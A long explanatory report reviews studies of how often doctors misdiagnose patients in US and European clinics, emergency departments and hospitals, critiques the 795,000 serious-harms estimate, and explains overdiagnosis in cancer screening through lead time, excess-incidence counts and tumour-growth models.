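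There are better reasons to think the 5.7% could be too low. Most researchers look for errors among patients who come back to the same hospital, but more than a third of misdiagnosed patients may go to a different one. Patients with minor illnesses may never come back. More than a million Americans a year probably visit an emergency department with dizziness caused by a harmless inner ear disorder. Newman-Toker and colleagues cite a trial in which emergency teams correctly diagnosed only nine of 68 such patients, and they estimate that US departments misdiagnose over 800,000 of these cases a year. These errors alone would amount to about 0.6% of all emergency visits, yet they rarely appear in malpractice claims or incident reports.

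A study has since used American rather than foreign data, but it measured something different. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* (Lin, Burke and colleagues, 2025) examined 302,837 emergency hospital admissions of people aged 65 and over with one of ten dangerous conditions, such as a stroke or heart attack. All were in Medicare, the US public insurance programme. In 4.5% of cases, an emergency department had sent the patient home in the previous nine days. Some of those visits must have been unrelated, since 1.2% of comparable people had visited an emergency department and gone home in the nine days before a randomly chosen date. After subtracting these background visits, the study estimated a potential diagnostic error rate of 3.2% (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 3.3%). With a 30-day window, the rate would have been 5.3%.

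The rates for individual conditions were generally lower than those in the AHRQ review. But the 3.2% is a percentage of admissions for ten conditions, not of emergency visits, so it can't be used to check the 5.7% figure. Lin and colleagues had only billing data and couldn't check the medical records, so they call the cases "potential" errors.

British data don't give an error rate per visit either. Hussain, Cooper and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic error in the emergency department*, confirmed 2,288 diagnostic errors in incident reports from emergency departments in England and Wales between 2013 and 2015. Staff file most of these reports voluntarily, so dividing the count by the number of visits would measure how often staff report errors more than how often they make them.

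The 5.7% rate is a reasonable estimate of how often emergency diagnoses turned out to be wrong at two European hospitals. No comparable study has tested whether it holds for the United States.

### Patients admitted from Swiss emergency departments

The Swiss research is more informative about patients ill enough to stay in hospital. In the Fribourg study published in September 2026, Ackfeld and colleagues found a diagnostic discrepancy in 52 of 515 patients admitted to internal medicine, or 10.1%. Half were missed or delayed diagnoses and half were wrong ones. The paper gives no confidence interval, but the counts imply one of about 8% to 13%. The interval for the Bern rate of 12.3% is about 10% to 15%, so chance alone could explain the difference between the two hospitals.

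The two studies also judged diagnoses by different rules. Ackfeld and colleagues accepted an emergency diagnosis if it explained the patient's main complaint and overlooked no warning signs, even if it differed from the discharge diagnosis. They say that some of the cases they accepted would count as discrepancies under broader criteria.

A bigger concern is that the study included only 515 of the 3,971 patients the hospital admitted from the emergency department to internal medicine during the study period. A patient could join only if the doctor filled in a questionnaire, and the hospital paid doctors ten Swiss francs for each one. Five of the 44 doctors supplied just over half the cases. Doctors may have favoured simple cases or quiet shifts, which would make the rate too low, but this can't be checked because nobody collected data on the patients left out.

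The two Swiss rates also don't represent emergency visits in general. Fribourg recorded 58,580 emergency visits during the study period, and fewer than 7% led to admission to internal medicine. Those admitted had an average age of 68, and 70% had at least two chronic illnesses. Patients admitted with vague or "non-specific" complaints, such as weakness, are even harder to diagnose, and Newman-Toker and colleagues cite an error rate of 54% for them.

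### Hospital wards

Errors made on the ward add to those made in the emergency department. Marx and colleagues reviewed emergency and ward care for 347 internal medicine patients at five hospitals around Bern in 2022, and found at least one missed opportunity in 15% (95% confidence interval 11.6% to 19.1%). The Fribourg rate is lower partly because Ackfeld and colleagues looked only at the emergency department's diagnosis. Adding the two rates would count some errors twice.

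Many of the hospital errors were delays of hours or days. In one case, doctors diagnosed a skin infection in a patient with a fever and a red, swollen leg, then suspected a blood clot in the lungs when the patient got worse overnight. The patient had necrotising fasciitis, an infection that rapidly destroys tissue, and surgeons operated the next morning. In general practice, the same infection might count as an error only if the doctor had sent the patient home, so hospitals' error rates are higher partly because reviewers can follow patients more closely there.

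Marx and colleagues judged that 43 of the 52 patients with an error had come to harm. The harm was major in five cases, meaning death, permanent disability or a life-threatening event. It was moderate in 30, such as a longer stay or an invasive procedure, and minor in eight. Patients with an error stayed for a median of 12.5 days, compared with five days for the others. Errors can prolong a stay, but doctors also have more opportunities to make them when a patient stays longer.

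The error rate was 21% among patients with three or more active conditions and 9% among the others. About half of the hospitals' patients consent to the use of their data for research, and the sample had a higher share of people with psychiatric or cognitive disorders than the eligible population. Patients with these disorders had a higher risk of error, so the overall error rate of 15% may be slightly too high for the hospitals as a whole.

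US researchers have mostly studied hospital patients whose condition had already worsened. Auerbach and colleagues (2024) reviewed adults who had died or moved to intensive care. Marx and colleagues cite several studies of high-risk US patients, including this one, with error rates from 6% to 23%. Such groups are useful for learning how errors happen, but they are likely to contain more errors than a random sample would, so the 23% can't be applied to all hospital patients.

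A US study by Dalal and colleagues (2025) is more comparable to the Swiss one because it used similar methods to review general medical patients at a single hospital. It found a 7% rate of "adverse diagnostic events", which are errors that harmed the patient. Marx and colleagues note that their own rate of 15% is higher, but it includes errors that did no harm. The matching Swiss figure is 43 harmed patients out of 347, or 12.4% (confidence interval about 9% to 16%), which is still higher than the US rate.

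### Rates per death

Autopsy studies measure misdiagnosis among patients who died, and most patients survive. The estimate that about 8% of patients who die in US hospitals have a major undetected diagnosis therefore can't be applied to all hospital patients. The missed diagnosis also didn't necessarily cause the death, since a patient dying of cancer might also have had an undetected blood clot. The 5.2% to 13% that the AHRQ review team cited covers only deaths that researchers attribute to the misdiagnosis. Researchers have to judge whether the patient would have survived with the right diagnosis, which an autopsy can't show by itself.

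### Whether the United States and Europe really differ

The table sets out the main rates. An asterisk marks a rate or confidence interval calculated here from published counts.

| Setting and country | Source | Denominator | What counted as an error | Rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics, US | Singh and colleagues | All adults, per year | Missed opportunity | 5.1% (roughly 3–8%*) |
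| Clinics, US | Singh and colleagues | Primary care visits | Missed opportunity | 2.4%* |
| General practice, England | Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues | Consultations | Missed opportunity, at least "possible" | 4.3% (3.6–5.2%) |
| Emergency department, Spain | Study cited by Newman-Toker and colleagues | Patients sent home | Initial and final diagnoses differed | 4.1% |
| Emergency department, Bern | Hautz and colleagues | Admitted patients | Meaningful change by discharge | 12.3% (10–15%*) |
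| Emergency departments, Spain and Bern combined | Newman-Toker and colleagues | Visits | As in the two studies | 5.7% (4.4–7.1%) |
| Emergency department, Fribourg | Ackfeld and colleagues | Patients admitted to internal medicine | Change by discharge, if identifiable earlier | 10.1% (8–13%*) |
| Hospitals, Switzerland | Marx and colleagues | Internal medicine patients | Missed opportunity | 15% (11.6–19.1%) |
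| Hospitals, Switzerland | Marx and colleagues | Internal medicine patients | Missed opportunity that caused harm | 12.4% (9–16%*) |
| Hospital, US | Dalal and colleagues | General medical patients | Error that caused harm | 7% |
| Hospitals, US | Auerbach and others | High-risk patients | Varies by study | 6–23% |
| Hospitals, US | Estimate from autopsies | Deaths | Major diagnosis undetected in life | About 8% |

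These studies provide no good evidence that doctors in American and English clinics make diagnostic errors at different rates. The US rate was 2.4% per visit. The English rate was 4.3% per visit including errors that reviewers thought merely possible, and 1.6% counting only likely or certain ones, so the US rate falls between the two. The headline US figure of 5.1% is higher than both English rates, but it isn't a per-visit rate, so it can't be compared directly with them.

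There is no US rate of misdiagnosis per emergency department visit to compare with the European rates. The AHRQ review mentions one direct comparison between the continents, in which diagnosing tears in the aorta took slightly longer in North America. A
 result for one uncommon disease is weak evidence about emergency care in general.

Hospital wards show the strongest sign of a real difference, with harmful errors affecting about 12% of the Swiss patients and 7% of the American ones. But the American figure comes from a single hospital, which can't represent the country. Marx and colleagues suggest that part of the gap may be due to their review process and their broader definition of error, which counted missed opportunities even when nobody reached a final diagnosis. Their reviewers independently agreed on an error in only 5% of patients, so a stricter rule for settling disagreements could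 have brought the Swiss rate below the American one. A Dutch rate of 14% is close to the Swiss 15%, but it comes from patients with shortness of breath, who may be harder to diagnose than the average patient.

To find out whether misdiagnosis rates differ between the United States and Europe, the same reviewers would need to apply the same rules to random samples of records from both. The records would need to come from many hospitals in each, because rates can vary widely within one country. In one study in the AHRQ review, the share of heart attacks that emergency departments missed ranged from 0% to 29% across hospitals.

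## How often dangerous diseases are missed, and how many people are harmed

Most people who see a doctor don't have a dangerous disease, so the error rate per visit can be low even when doctors miss a large share of those who do. To find the miss rate, researchers divide the number of missed cases by the number of people who turned out to have the disease, rather than by everyone who sought care. The miss rate equals one minus the sensitivity of ordinary diagnosis, which makes it easier than a per-visit rate to compare with the published sensitivity of a test or an AI system. It doesn't count people whom doctors wrongly diagnosed with the disease.

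*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the misdiagnosis of dangerous diseases kills or permanently disables 795,000 Americans a year. This is the most widely quoted US figure of its kind, but it does not come from a direct count of patients.

### How the 795,000 estimate works

The researchers chose 15 diseases: five vascular events (such as strokes, heart attacks and blood clots), five infections and five cancers. For each disease they made the same calculation:

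- Serious harms = new cases per year × share missed or diagnosed late × share of those errors that end in death or permanent disability

For stroke, this is 952,000 cases × 17.5% × about 56%, or roughly 94,000 people.

The numbers of vascular events and infections come from US hospital discharge records for 2012 to 2014. This assumes that nearly everyone with one of these diseases eventually reaches a hospital. The cancer numbers come from registries. The miss rates come from 47 earlier studies covering about 943,000 patients, some of them outside the United States.

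Few of those studies recorded what happened to patients after doctors missed their disease. The team therefore used the average from five general studies of diagnostic error, in which 374 of 1,216 errors (30.8%) led to death or permanent disability. They adjusted this average for each disease using malpractice claims. For example, stroke claims involve severe harm more often than most, so a missed stroke counts as about 1.8 times as harmful as the average error.

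| Disease | New US cases per year | Missed or diagnosed late (plausible range) | Deaths and permanent disabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 952,000 | 17.5% (9.5–27.3%) | 94,000 |
| Sepsis | 1,345,000 | 9.9% (2.8–20.6%) | 79,000 |
| Pneumonia | 1,469,000 | 9.5% (2.3–14.3%) | 68,000 |
| Clots in the veins or lungs | 320,000 | 20.4% (17.0–23.9%) | 35,000 |
| Lung cancer | 224,000 | 22.5% (11.3–37.8%) | 32,000 |
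| Clots in the arteries | 173,000 | 23.9% (18.9–29.5%) | 22,000 |
| Aortic aneurysm and dissection | 96,000 | 35.6% (21.0–51.7%) | 21,000 |
| Breast cancer | 235,000 | 8.9% (8.5–26.3%) | 11,000 |
| Heart attack | 1,242,000 | 1.5% (1.0–2.2%) | 10,000 |
| Colorectal cancer | 137,000 | 9.6% (8.4–47.7%) | 8,000 |
| Meningitis and encephalitis | 47,000 | 25.6% (20.8–30.8%) | 7,000 |
| Spinal abscess | 14,000 | 62.1% (54.6–69.2%) | 5,000 |
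| Endocarditis (heart valve infection) | 34,000 | 25.5% (21.7–29.6%) | 5,000 |
| Melanoma | 76,000 | 13.6% (6.8–25.0%) | 4,000 |
| Prostate cancer | 233,000 | 2.4% (1.7–13.8%) | 3,000 |

The 15 diseases account for 403,000 serious harms. The team estimated another 200,000 from all other vascular events, infections and cancers by assuming that doctors miss them as often as the five named diseases in the same category. The total is 603,000 serious harms among 13.7 million cases. On average, doctors missed or delayed the diagnosis in 11.1% of these cases, and 4.4% of all patients died or became permanently disabled as a result.

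The last step adds all other dangerous diseases to the estimate. Earlier clinical studies had attributed 75.8% of serious harm from misdiagnosis to vascular events, infections and cancers, so the team divided 603,000 by 0.758 to get 795,000. They classed 371,000 of these harms as deaths and 424,000 as disabilities. Only about half of the total comes from diseases whose miss rates were estimated individually.

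The team calculated a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000 by running the calculation millions of times with different input values. This range is the range for the three main categories divided by 0.758, so it doesn't include any uncertainty in the 0.758.

### Why miss rates vary so much between diseases

Heart attacks are common, and doctors have spent half a century improving blood tests, electrocardiograms and routine procedures for chest pain. Strokes are nearly as common but harder to recognise, especially when they cause dizziness. *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?* (Newman-Toker, 2025) reports that emergency departments miss strokes that cause dizziness about 14 times as often as those that cause weakness.

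Some of the variation comes from differences in which patients the studies included and how they defined a late diagnosis. The 62% for spinal abscess comes from pooling 119 patients from the US veterans' health system with 63 from a single emergency department between 1992 and 2002. The rate for endocarditis comes from a French study that counted a diagnosis as late if it came more than a month after the first symptoms, so the delay includes any time before the patient saw a doctor.

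The miss rate for cancer depends heavily on how long a diagnosis must be delayed before it counts as missed. *Rate of diagnostic errors and serious misdiagnosis-related harms for major vascular events* (Newman-Toker, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the sources for most of the rates. In the breast cancer study, 26.3% of patients waited more than 60 days for a diagnosis and 8.9% waited more than 180 days. Newman-Toker and colleagues first used the shorter delays, but switched to the longer ones because cancer specialists thought the resulting error rates were too high. The 8.9% error rate for breast cancer is therefore the share of patients who waited more than 180 days for a diagnosis, not the share of tumours that radiologists overlooked on mammograms.

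The rates have also changed between papers. The 2020 paper put the share of strokes that are missed at 8.7%, and the 2023 paper used 17.5% after a newer review of the evidence. This revision roughly doubled the estimated number of people harmed by missed strokes.

### Objections to the estimate

The main published critique is an editorial by Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023), *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?* They accept that misdiagnosis seriously harms a very large number of people but think the estimated total is probably too high.

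Their most important objection is to the estimate that 30.8% of errors led to death or permanent disability, because every disease's total depends on it. The five studies behind it gave figures from 16% to 55%. In two of them, doctors recalled an error, and they are likely to remember the worst ones. Another used voluntary incident reports, which can miss serious events. The other two used medical records of patients selected for warning signs, who were more likely to have been harmed.

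One of those record reviews is the primary care study behind the estimate that 12 million US adults a year experience an outpatient error. Of its 190 confirmed errors, 141 came from visits followed by an unplanned hospital admission, but such visits account for less than a fifth of errors in the whole population. Using the 190 cases without correcting for this overrepresentation makes the average error look more harmful than it is.

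The share also depends on what counts as an error. In the Swiss hospital study by Marx and colleagues, only five of 52 patients with an error (9.6%) suffered major harm, but many of the errors were delays of a few hours. A broader definition of error raises the error rate and lowers the share of errors that cause harm. Multiplying an error rate from a study with a broad definition by a harm rate from a study with a narrow one would therefore overestimate harm. Newman-Toker's team recognised this problem in 2020 and relied on specialists to judge whether the combined rates were believable.

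The editorial also questions the number of cases, because the team counted a disease if it was either the main diagnosis on the hospital record or the first secondary one. Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues argue that a missed disease that killed or disabled a patient would usually be the main diagnosis, and that US hospitals have financial reasons to record many secondary ones. Counting only main diagnoses cuts the total to 549,000, with a range of 454,000 to 725,000. They consider this figure more accurate, and their reasoning is persuasive.

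They also object to saying that errors caused all these harms, and prefer "contributed to", because some patients would have died even with a prompt diagnosis. Researchers would need a comparison group to estimate how many.

### Checks against other evidence

The 371,000 deaths would be 14.1% of all US deaths in 2014. Autopsy research suggests that 8.4% of patients who die in US hospitals have a major diagnostic error, and that the error directly led to death in only about half of these cases. Newman-Toker's team argues in the 2023 supplement to *Burden of Serious Harms from Diagnostic Error in the USA* that the rate for all deaths should be higher, because autopsies don't reveal errors that doctors corrected too late. If a clinic sends home a patient with a bleeding brain aneurysm and a hospital diagnoses it correctly a week later, an autopsy will find no error. Such errors could explain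 part of the gap, but nobody has measured how much.

In the supplement, the team also added up harms by place of care and got 855,000. This total is close to 795,000 but is only weak evidence for it, because about 84% of it depends on the emergency department rate, which came from the disputed AHRQ review. That rate gave 430,000 harms in emergency departments, and the team scaled it down to estimate the clinic rates, which gave another 291,000.

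Estimates for hospital inpatients also vary widely. The supplement put serious harms from misdiagnosis among inpatients at about 135,000 a year. In 2025, Newman-Toker used the study by Dalal and colleagues, from a single Boston hospital, to calculate about 376,000. The confidence interval in that study gives a range of about 190,000 to 570,000. Newman-Toker also raised the overall estimate from 795,000 to 909,000 to account for growth in medical visits, without measuring error rates again.

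A Yale analysis of eight studies, reported by Medical Xpress (2020), gave a much lower estimate of just over 22,000 preventable deaths a year among US hospital patients, from medical errors of every kind. The 371,000 figure covers all places of care and includes deaths that a prompt diagnosis might not have prevented. The two figures measure such different things that neither disproves the other.

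### What the Medicare study found

The study of older Medicare patients by Lin and colleagues found much lower rates. Of 302,837 emergency admissions, 4.5% followed a discharge from an emergency department in the previous nine days. Subtracting the 1.2% expected by chance gives the study's overall rate of 3.2% (the figures don't subtract exactly because of rounding).

The rates were again highest for the rarer diseases:

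- Spinal abscess: 15.6% (95% confidence interval 11.9% to 19.3%)
- Meningitis or encephalitis: 10.9% (9.3% to 12.5%)
- Blood clot in the lungs: 4.0%
- Spontaneous bleeding in the brain: 2.1% (1.9% to 2.4%)

The missed-diagnosis rate for stroke was 5.7% with a 30-day look-back, about a third of the 17.5% that Newman-Toker's team used. The rate for spinal abscess was about a quarter of their figure.

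Much of the gap arises because Lin and colleagues counted only cases in which an emergency department sent a patient home and the patient later returned to hospital. They couldn't detect a family doctor's mistake or a diagnosis that took 12 hours within a single visit. They also excluded emergency visits on the day of admission or the day before, because these were often transfers between hospitals. Hours matter when a patient has a tear in the aorta, so this method will overlook many harmful delays in diagnosing it. It also leaves out patients who died at home and those whose disease nobody diagnosed.

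The average of 3.2% also covers a different mix of diseases from the 11.1%. Strokes and heart attacks made up 78% of the Medicare admissions, and doctors rarely miss heart attacks. The study didn't include sepsis, pneumonia or cancer.

Lin and colleagues applied one rule to every patient and removed visits that were probably unrelated. Newman-Toker's team combined studies that used different rules, and some of those studies counted long delays whether or not a doctor could have prevented them. Lin's Medicare rates are the better guide to how often US emergency departments send home older patients who have one of these diseases. They are probably too low as estimates of all missed and delayed diagnoses. Newman-Toker's rates are more relevant for that purpose but much less certain.

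The two studies also differ on harm. In the Medicare study, 15.7% of patients with a potential error died within 30 days of admission, compared with 14.9% of the others, after adjustment for age and other illnesses. The difference is 0.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 1.4). Newman-Toker's figures imply that when one of the five types of vascular event is missed, about a quarter of patients die because of the error.

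The Medicare difference is probably an underestimate, since over a quarter of the earlier visits were unrelated to the later illness. Doctors are also more likely to miss mild cases, which are less often fatal. Among patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), 25.3% of those with a potential error died, compared with 36.3% of those without one. Being sent home can't have protected them, and when other researchers compared only patients with the mildest bleeds, those whom doctors had misdiagnosed did worse.

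The 36.3% also shows why counting later deaths is a poor way to measure the harm a missed diagnosis caused. To support their harm rates, Newman-Toker and colleagues cited a study in which 27 of 53 patients with a missed subarachnoid haemorrhage were dead or disabled a year later. Many would have died or become disabled anyway, because the disease is very dangerous even when doctors recognise it at once.

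### Why the US totals differ

Three totals for diagnostic errors in the United States measure different things, but people often quote them as competing estimates of the same thing. A larger total from 2025 adds to the confusion.

| Errors per year | What the total counts | Where | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 million | Missed or late diagnoses of dangerous diseases | All places of care | 1.51 million vascular events, infections and cancers ÷ 0.585 |
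| 7.4 million | Visits with any diagnostic error | Emergency departments | 5.7% of 130 million visits |
| 12 million | Adults affected by an error | Outpatient clinics | 5.08% of adults |
| 75 million | Diagnostic errors of any kind | All places of care | About 6.2% of visits |

The 2.6 million covers all places of care, but it can be smaller than the other totals because it includes only dangerous diseases. Newman-Toker estimates that doctors may misdiagnose five million cases a year of one harmless inner ear disorder that causes dizziness. The totals shouldn't be added together, because a stroke missed in an emergency department is included in both the 2.6 million and the 7.4 million, and because the 12 million are people while the 7.4 million are visits.

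A second figure of 2.6 million adds to the confusion. The AHRQ review estimated that misdiagnosis harms patients in 2.0% of 130 million emergency visits, which is also 2.6 million. An article on MDedge describes the 2.0% as a share of misdiagnosed patients, which would mean only about 150,000 were harmed. But in the article's own example of an average department, 500 of 1,400 errors are harmful, which is over a third.

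The estimate of 75 million is probably too high even if the studies behind it are right. It comes from applying a rate of 6.3% to visits to primary care doctors and specialists, but 6.3% matches the US rate per patient over a year. The rate per visit is about 2.4%, which would give a total of roughly 35 million. Newman-Toker's team used 2.4% in 2020 and got about 31 million.

Estimates of 100 million or more wrong diagnoses in the US come from multiplying the number of medical visits by 10–15%, the share of diagnoses that experts believe are wrong. Most visits don't produce a new diagnosis, so an error rate for diagnoses shouldn't be applied to all visits.

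### Delayed cancer diagnosis and total harm in Europe

European figures for missed cancer, like the American ones, depend on how long a delay counts as a miss. The 2.4% rate for prostate cancer in the US estimate comes from British family doctors' records for 1998 to 2009. Of 1,763 patients, 13.8% waited more than a month for a diagnosis after reporting warning symptoms, and 2.4% waited more than six months. The British rate may not apply to the United States, where doctors find many prostate cancers by screening men without symptoms.

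Another common measure is the share of cancers that doctors first diagnose after an emergency, such as a blocked bowel. In England's cancer registry, this share is roughly one in five. The share is higher for cancers that cause few early symptoms, such as pancreatic cancer.

An emergency diagnosis may indicate a delay, but it doesn't prove a misdiagnosis. Some patients had no symptoms before the emergency, and others had symptoms but hadn't seen a doctor. The measure also leaves out a patient who visited a family doctor five times before getting an ordinary referral. To calculate a miss rate, researchers would have to check patients' earlier records for signs that a doctor should have acted on.

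There appears to be no European counterpart to the 795,000 estimate. The nearest is a rough calculation by Newman-Toker and colleagues for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States and much of Europe. They multiplied 1.3 billion people by 6.5 doctor's visits per person a year, applied the US rate of serious harm per visit (about 0.08%), and got roughly seven million deaths and permanent disabilities a year.

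This calculation assumes that each visit adds as much risk as a visit in the United States. Americans averaged only about 3.3 visits a year on the paper's figures, so it implies that people across the OECD suffer serious harm about twice as often. But the extra visits could be for minor problems, or could give doctors more chances to correct an earlier mistake. Applying the US rate per person would give about 3.2 million.

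## What counts as overdiagnosis

*Overdiagnosis in Cancer* (Welch and Black, 2010) defines overdiagnosis as the diagnosis of a condition that "would otherwise not go on to cause symptoms or death". Most of the research concerns cancer screening. For example, a radiologist sees a small tumour on a mammogram, a doctor takes a biopsy, and the pathologist correctly reports cancer, but without screening the woman would have lived out her life unaware of the tumour. Overdiagnosis harms patients even though the diagnosis is correct, so the methods used to count missed strokes and late cancers can't detect it.

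An overdiagnosed patient can only be harmed by the diagnosis. Treatment can't lengthen her life, because the tumour was never going to shorten it, but it can still cause pain and side effects and expose her to the ordinary risks of surgery. The 2025 review *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* adds the fear and stigma of the label, and possible trouble getting life insurance. The patient will probably never suspect that the diagnosis only harmed her, because she is alive and free of cancer, just like a woman whose life the treatment saved. The Lown Institute's *What exactly do we mean by overdiagnosis?* notes that many people tell stories of being saved by screening, but few tell of being harmed by it.

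### False positives, overtreatment and wider definitions

| | Does the patient have the disease? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | No | A test wrongly indicates disease |
| Misdiagnosis | Sometimes | Doctors miss the disease, find it late or name the wrong one |
| Overdiagnosis | Yes | The disease would never have caused symptoms or death |
| Overtreatment | Sometimes | The treatment does the patient no good |
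| Widened definition | Yes, but only under the new rule | Some of the newly labelled people gain nothing from the label |

A biopsy usually exposes a false positive within weeks. With overdiagnosis, the biopsy confirms the disease.

Overtreatment often follows overdiagnosis but doesn't have to. A man with a small prostate cancer can choose regular checks ("active surveillance") instead of surgery. If the cancer would never have caused him problems, he was still overdiagnosed and goes through years of anxiety and repeat tests, but he avoids the operation.

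Wider disease definitions are harder to separate from overdiagnosis. Carter, Rogers and colleagues (2015), in *The challenge of overdiagnosis begins with its definition*, give the example of high blood pressure, for which the threshold fell from 160/100 to 140/90. Someone with a reading of 150/95 went from healthy to ill without any change in their body. Treatment will prevent strokes in some of these people, and only those who would never have had any trouble are overdiagnosed. Johnstone, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *De‐diagnosing chronic lymphocytic leukaemia*, go further and argue that the current criteria for this blood cancer themselves amount to overdiagnosis, because they impose a frightening label without benefit. They consider taking the diagnosis away from some patients. Moynihan, Henry and Moons (2014), in *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment*, write that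 the panels that change definitions seldom check for this harm.

Writers have used the word "overdiagnosis" loosely for a century. The first paper to mention it was about tuberculosis diagnosed in people who had no tuberculosis bacteria. *Trends in use of the new MeSH term "overdiagnosis"* (2025) points out that this would now be a misdiagnosis. Carter and colleagues complain that people also use the word for every kind of excessive medicine, and suggest calling that "too much medicine" instead. "Overdetection" is also ambiguous. Carter and colleagues apply it to real but harmless disease, while the 2025 review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* applies it to false positives.

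### Why nobody can point to the patient

Doctors can be sure that a cancer was harmless only if they leave it alone until the patient dies of something else. They tend to treat everybody instead, because at diagnosis they can't tell a harmless cancer from a dangerous one. After treatment, nobody can find out what the tumour would have done.

For most cancers, researchers can only estimate how many people in a large group are overdiagnosed, but Welch and Black describe a rare exception. Japan once screened babies for neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, and diagnoses in the screened age group rose almost fivefold. Some doctors suspected overdiagnosis and offered the parents of 17 babies with small tumours the choice to monitor the tumours instead of treating them. Eleven couples accepted, and all 11 tumours shrank on their own.

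### A simple model of overdiagnosis

Some tumours never progress, perhaps because they outgrow their blood supply or the immune system contains them, and a few regress. Others grow, but the patient dies of another cause before symptoms appear. Whether that happens depends on the size of the tumour when screening finds it, how fast it grows and how likely the patient is to die of something else.

A short formula combines these two sources of overdiagnosis. Imagine a group of people in whom screening has just found cancer. A share *f* of the tumours will never progress. The rest would surface as symptoms at a steady yearly rate *s*, and the patients die of other causes at a steady yearly rate *m*. For a patient with a progressive tumour, the chance that neither event has happened after *t* years is e^(−(m+s)t). Multiplying this by *m* and adding up over all future years gives the chance that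 death comes first, which is m/(m + s). Therefore:

- Overdiagnosed share = f + (1 − f) × m/(m + s)

Suppose that every tumour is progressive (f = 0) and that symptoms would appear after five years on average (s = 0.2). About 2% of the cancers are then overdiagnosed in people with a 0.5% yearly risk of death (m = 0.005), compared with about 13% in older people with a 3% yearly risk (m = 0.03), although the test and the tumours are the same. If one tumour in ten never progresses, the shares rise to 12% and 22%. Most of the overdiagnosis in the younger group then comes from non-progressive tumours, while more than half in the older group comes from deaths from other causes.

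A more sensitive test can also raise the overdiagnosed share. It finds smaller tumours, which usually take longer to cause symptoms, so *s* falls. If every tumour is progressive, halving *s* to 0.1 in the older group raises the share from 13% to 23%.

Published estimates show the same effect of age. *Estimation of Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis in a U.S. Breast Screening Cohort* (Ryser, Lange and colleagues, 2022) modelled women who have a mammogram every two years. It estimated that 3.1% of the cancers found at age 50, and 18.1% of those found at 74, were progressive tumours that would not have caused symptoms before the woman died of something else. Non-progressive tumours made up another 8.4% at age 50 and 5.5% at 74. Progressive tumours took an average of 6.6 years to cause symptoms, which makes *s* about 0.15. The formula matches these results if *m* is about 0.005 at age 50 and 0.036 at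 74. The second value is an average over the years after the mammogram, because real death rates rise with age and the formula holds them constant.

### Lead time

Lead time is the time between a diagnosis by screening and the date when symptoms would have led to one. If a mammogram finds a tumour in a 66-year-old woman that would have caused a lump when she was 71, the lead time is five years. If she dies of a heart attack at 69, the lead time was longer than the rest of her life, and the cancer was overdiagnosed. A tumour that never progresses has an infinite lead time. In the formula, the average lead time of progressive tumours is 1/s.

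Screening finds some cancers years before they would otherwise have been diagnosed, and this lead time makes overdiagnosis hard to count. When a country starts screening, the number of diagnoses jumps even if all the cancers found early were dangerous. Researchers have two main ways of separating the early diagnoses from the unnecessary ones.

### Counting excess cancers

The more direct method compares the number of cancers diagnosed in people invited to screening with the number in similar people who were not invited. Ten years into a mammography trial in Malmö, Sweden, doctors had diagnosed 741 breast cancers in the screening group and 591 in the control group. If screening had only led to earlier diagnosis of the 150 extra cancers, the control group should eventually have caught up. Over the next 15 years the gap shrank by 35, and Welch and Black attribute the remaining 115 cancers to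 overdiagnosis.

The percentage depends on the denominator. The 115 cancers are 16% of all those diagnosed in the screening group and 24% of the roughly 477 that screening found. A woman whose mammogram has just led to a cancer diagnosis would want to know the higher figure. The researcher Louise Davies and colleagues, whose work the Lown Institute summarises, recommend dividing by everyone screened, which gives a far smaller number because most of those women never have cancer.

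The excess-incidence method assumes that the screened and control groups would have had the same number of cancers without screening, and that researchers waited long enough for cancers that screening finds early to appear in the controls. Duffy and Parmar (2013), in *Overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*, say that a trial would need controls who were never screened and follow-up of both groups until death or for more than two decades. None of the breast screening trials had both.

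Ending follow-up too soon exaggerates overdiagnosis. In an Italian programme that had been running for five years, the excess of breast cancers was 36.2%, but *Estimate of overdiagnosis of breast cancer due to mammography* (2006) put it at 4.6% after correcting for lead time. In Fred Hutch's *Getting real(istic) about overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*, the biostatistician Ruth Etzioni says that US diagnoses of prostate cancer doubled when screening spread around 1990. Her team calculated that fewer than 20% of the cancers were overdiagnosed, rather than the half that the doubling would suggest. Screening among the controls understates overdiagnosis, because it adds harmless cancers to both groups and hides part of the excess.

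### Modelling how tumours develop

The other method, natural-history modelling, estimates lead times and then compares them with how long people of the same age usually live. Ryser and colleagues used the records of 35,986 American women, 718 of whom developed breast cancer. If a woman had three clear mammograms and a cancer on the fourth, her tumour may have appeared after the third or been missed earlier. The model assigns probabilities to such possibilities for every woman, and the researchers estimated the tumour growth rate, share of non-progressive tumours and test sensitivity that best fit all the records together.

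The result can only be right if the model describes tumours correctly. Modellers usually assume that lead times follow a simple mathematical curve, and many have assumed that every tumour progresses. Vratanar and Pohar Perme (2026), in *Estimating lead time and overdiagnosis in cancer screening programmes*, show how much the latter assumption matters. They fitted two models to the same data from Slovenia's breast screening programme:

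- If every tumour progresses, the average lead time is 3.8 years.
- If some tumours don't, 30% of those found by screening are non-progressive, and the average lead time of the others is 1.8 years.

With a yearly risk of death of 1%, the simple formula would give an overdiagnosed share of about 4% under the first model and 31% under the second. The second model fitted the data better, and with actual Slovenian death rates it gave 33%. The assumption made less difference in the American study, where treating every tumour as progressive lowered the estimate from 15.4% to 10.9%.

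A model can also fit the data well and still be wrong, because a few tumours that never progress can produce similar records to many that progress slowly. Ryser and colleagues checked that their data could distinguish between such explanations, and they say that earlier modellers who allowed for non-progressive tumours had not checked this.

Counts of excess cancers generally give much higher estimates than models do. The two nearly agreed in Slovenia, at 36% and 33%, but this doesn't confirm either figure. Vratanar and Pohar Perme chose the lead times that best accounted for the excess, so their model's estimate was bound to be close to the count. A long trial with unscreened controls needs the fewest assumptions, but such trials are old, and today's mammograms probably reveal smaller tumours than older mammograms did. Few unscreened people remain for comparison where nearly everyone has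 been offered screening, so researchers there have to rely more on models.

### Three hard cases

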